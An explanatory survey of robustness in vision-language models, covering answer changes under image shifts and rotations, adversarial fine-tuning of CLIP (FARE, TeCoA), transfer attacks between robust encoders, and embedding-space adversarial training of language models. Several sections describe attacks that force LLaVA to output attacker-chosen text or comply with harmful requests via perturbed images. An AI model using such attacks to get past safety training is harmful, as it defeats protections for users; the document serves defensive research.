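A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping them around the frame, and rotated them by 30 degrees in either direction on an enlarged canvas to avoid cropping. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on the newer Qwen3-VL-2B with a different set of questions. In the table, "answers" is the share of all altered pictures on which the answer changed, and "pictures" is the share of originals for which at least one alteration changed the answer.

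| Model | Shift: answers | Shift: pictures | Rotation: answers | Rotation: pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 14% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6% | 17% | 12% | 17% |

These are changed answers, which need not be errors. On Qwen3-VL-2B, shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so accuracy hardly changed. The correct answer to some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, also depends on the picture's orientation. GPT-4o changed about 8% of its answers whether the picture was shifted, rotated, padded or shrunk, which suggests that some of the changes might also occur between two runs on an identical picture.

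The two studies' findings differ on the effect of model size. Wani and colleagues report that larger models are more accurate but no more robust, while in Rosenfeld and colleagues' results the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL is clearly steadier than the 3-billion-parameter version. Neither study tested a model known to be adversarially trained. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also several generations old, so their figures may not hold for current models.

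Measuring a model's internal features doesn't reliably show whether its answers will stay the same either. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that the image encoders of large pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2, produce similar features for a picture and its rotated copy up to about 30 degrees, and less similar ones beyond that. But in Qwen3-VL-2B, 6% of answers changed under shifts even though the average feature similarity was about 0.99 out of 1.

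### How to fine-tune CLIP inside an ℓ∞ ball

CLIP has an image encoder φ, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which does the same for a phrase. To classify a picture, the program embeds phrases such as "A photo of a dog" and picks the one whose embedding is closest in direction to the picture's, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it requires no training on the particular classes. Many vision-language models, including LLaVA, also use CLIP's image encoder.

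Undefended CLIP has no robustness to ℓ∞ noise. The earlier remedy, TeCoA, applies ordinary adversarial training to the encoder, using ImageNet pictures and the names of their classes. This protects the encoder but distorts its embeddings for things outside ImageNet. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, propose a method called FARE, which uses no labels. For each picture x it minimises

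$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

where φ_Org is the original encoder, which stays fixed. PGD looks for the picture z in the ball whose embedding has moved furthest from the original embedding of x, and training pulls it back. If the loss is small, every picture in the ball has nearly the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one, so the new encoder can replace the old one in LLaVA without retraining the rest.

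Limiting how far an embedding moves also limits the effect on classification. Moving an embedding of length r by a distance d changes its cosine with any phrase by at most 2d/r, so if the length is 10 and the distance is 0.5, each cosine changes by no more than 0.1. As with other norm-bounded training, the loss does not limit how far the embedding moves when a picture is rotated or its pixels are recoloured.

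Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for two passes through ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per image, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They used perturbation bounds of 2/255 and 4/255, and the second is standard for ImageNet.

### Robust CLIP past its training bound

Attacking the encoders trained at 2/255 with perturbations of 4/255 directly tests robustness outside the training ball. The table gives average accuracy under two AutoAttack attacks, over 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning.

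| Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

When the attack doubles from 2/255 to 4/255, the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 keeps about 62% of its robust accuracy and the FARE encoder about 48%. The CIFAR-10 network of Shaeiri and colleagues kept a third when the attack doubled, but that was a larger increase, from 8/255 to 16/255, so large pretrained encoders aren't necessarily more robust to doubling. Schlarmann and colleagues say that a person would notice a change of 4/255 only by looking closely, so the losses can't be explained by attacks changing an image's correct label.

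The same encoders almost always withstood an attack with a harder goal. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence chosen by the attacker. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts at 4/255 succeeded. With the encoders trained at 2/255, five attempts succeeded for TeCoA and three for FARE, and with those trained at 4/255, none did. Causing any wrong answer is easier, so these low rates don't show that the encoder still represents the picture correctly.

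Schlarmann and colleagues also tested much larger changes, in which the attacker alters a picture to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests when the picture was unaltered and 24 at 16/255. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it complied with 13 when the picture was unaltered, 15 at 16/255 and 23 at 64/255. Protection here seems to extend to several times the training bound, but they call the test preliminary and warn that better attacks may lower the apparent robustness.

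Later work also reports larger bounds, but some of its tests don't show how an encoder performs beyond the bound it was trained on. In some of the tests in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), for example, the attack bound increases with the training bound.

### Other norms, sparse changes and rotations

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, attacked encoders trained at an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 with ℓ2 changes of length up to 3. The encoders had to decide which of two pictures looks more like a third. An ℓ2 change of length 3 can turn three pixels from black to white, which far exceeds the ℓ∞ bound. But for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the longest change within the ℓ∞ bound has about twice that ℓ2 length.

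On NIGHTS, a dataset of detailed synthetic pictures, protection carried over well to the ℓ2 attack for two encoders. A small TeCoA encoder scored 79.1% under the ℓ∞ attack and 79.7% under the ℓ2 attack, and a DINO encoder fine-tuned with FARE scored 72.2% and 73.2%. A larger CLIP encoder fine-tuned with FARE fell from 65.4% under ℓ∞ to 52.2% under ℓ2. On BAPPS, which uses small patches of real photographs, the same CLIP encoder fell from 14.2% to 4.9%. These results directly test a norm not used in training, but on similarity judgements rather than labels.

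The evidence on sparse changes is indirect. *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) changed about 1% of the pixels in each picture, all on two thin crossing lines. Accuracy on 300 photographs fell from 93% to 41% for the original CLIP and from 97% to 30% for an open-CLIP model, but none of the encoders had adversarial training. The attack also limits how much each pixel may change, so an ℓ∞-trained encoder might resist it fairly well, as ℓ∞-trained networks resisted the hidden sparse changes of Croce and Hein. An attack that can turn a few pixels fully black or white would be a harder test.

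There seems to be no published test of a robust CLIP encoder against such an attack or against a search over rotations and shifts, and the 2025 comparison of pretrained classifiers left out both. A first experiment on shifts and rotations would be simple to run, because Rosenfeld and colleagues measured LLaVA-1.5-7B with its ordinary encoder and Schlarmann and colleagues put their robust encoders into the same model. Repeating the shifts and rotations with both kinds of encoder would show whether ℓ∞ training makes the model's answers more or less steady, or has no effect.

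### Attacks that transfer between robust encoders

Robust models make errors even within the norm bound, and an attacker may be able to find them without access to the model. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) created adversarial images using one model and tested them on another, without querying the second. They used 500 images that every model had handled correctly before the attack. The headline figure, an 80.4% success rate at 4/255, is for programs that try to clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier, not for adversarially trained models.

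For adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, the rates at 4/255 were much lower. Pictures made on one of four robust classifiers fooled the others 5.8% of the time on average, while direct attacks succeeded 14% to 42% of the time. Sharing an architecture didn't help the attacker, as pictures made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also put four encoders into LLaVA in turn and attacked its answers to questions about pictures. SimCLIP is another method that fine-tunes CLIP without labels. These are the success rates at 4/255:

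| Pictures made on | Original CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% |

Adversarial images crafted against FARE fool SimCLIP nearly as often as images crafted against SimCLIP itself (11.6% versus 12.8%). FARE and SimCLIP use similar training methods. Attacks transfer only about half as well to and from TeCoA, which trains on labels. Keeping an encoder like FARE or SimCLIP secret therefore adds little protection if a similar one is public.

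All these rates are probably too low, because the attack was weak. It changed only 35.0% of LLaVA's correct answers with the original CLIP encoder. At the same bound, the attacks of Schlarmann and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the same version of LLaVA from 74.5% to zero on questions from the same collection.

At 16/255, attacks transferred far more often, succeeding 37.2% of the time on average between robust classifiers and 24% to 35% of the time for each pair of robust encoders. Wang, Zheng and colleagues give these results less weight because changes of this size can damage the picture enough to cause errors in any model. But damage alone is unlikely to explain the encoders' errors. Pictures made on the original CLIP at 16/255 still fooled the robust encoders less than 1% of the time, so the pattern of the change matters as well as its size.

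The bounds used to train the robust models are not reported. The usual ImageNet bound is 4/255, so the results at 16/255 probably show how protection declines beyond the training bound. The results at 4/255 concern errors that remain at the usual bound. Neither set of results covers rotations or changes to a few pixels.

### Embedding-space training of language models

Language models have a related problem. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turn each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding. Adversarial training can use gradients to find a small, bounded, damaging change to add to these vectors, much as it does with pixels. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) takes this approach, which is much faster than searching through possible wordings.

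Someone who types a prompt can only replace, add or remove whole tokens, not make a small change to a vector. If the nearest other token is at a distance of 1 and the training bound is 0.1, every substitution lies outside the ball covered by training. As in a few-pixel attack, the attacker changes few positions, but each by a large amount.

Protection against continuous changes in embedding space may carry over to real text, but the evidence suggests that it does so incompletely. *MixAT* (2025) compared training on continuous changes, on a limited set of discrete ones, and on a mixture. Training on only one kind limited how well the protection generalised, while the mixture produced models that were significantly more robust against a wide range of attacks. This is direct evidence about bounded training, but it covers only text models, so it doesn't show how an image encoder would respond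 to a rotated photograph.
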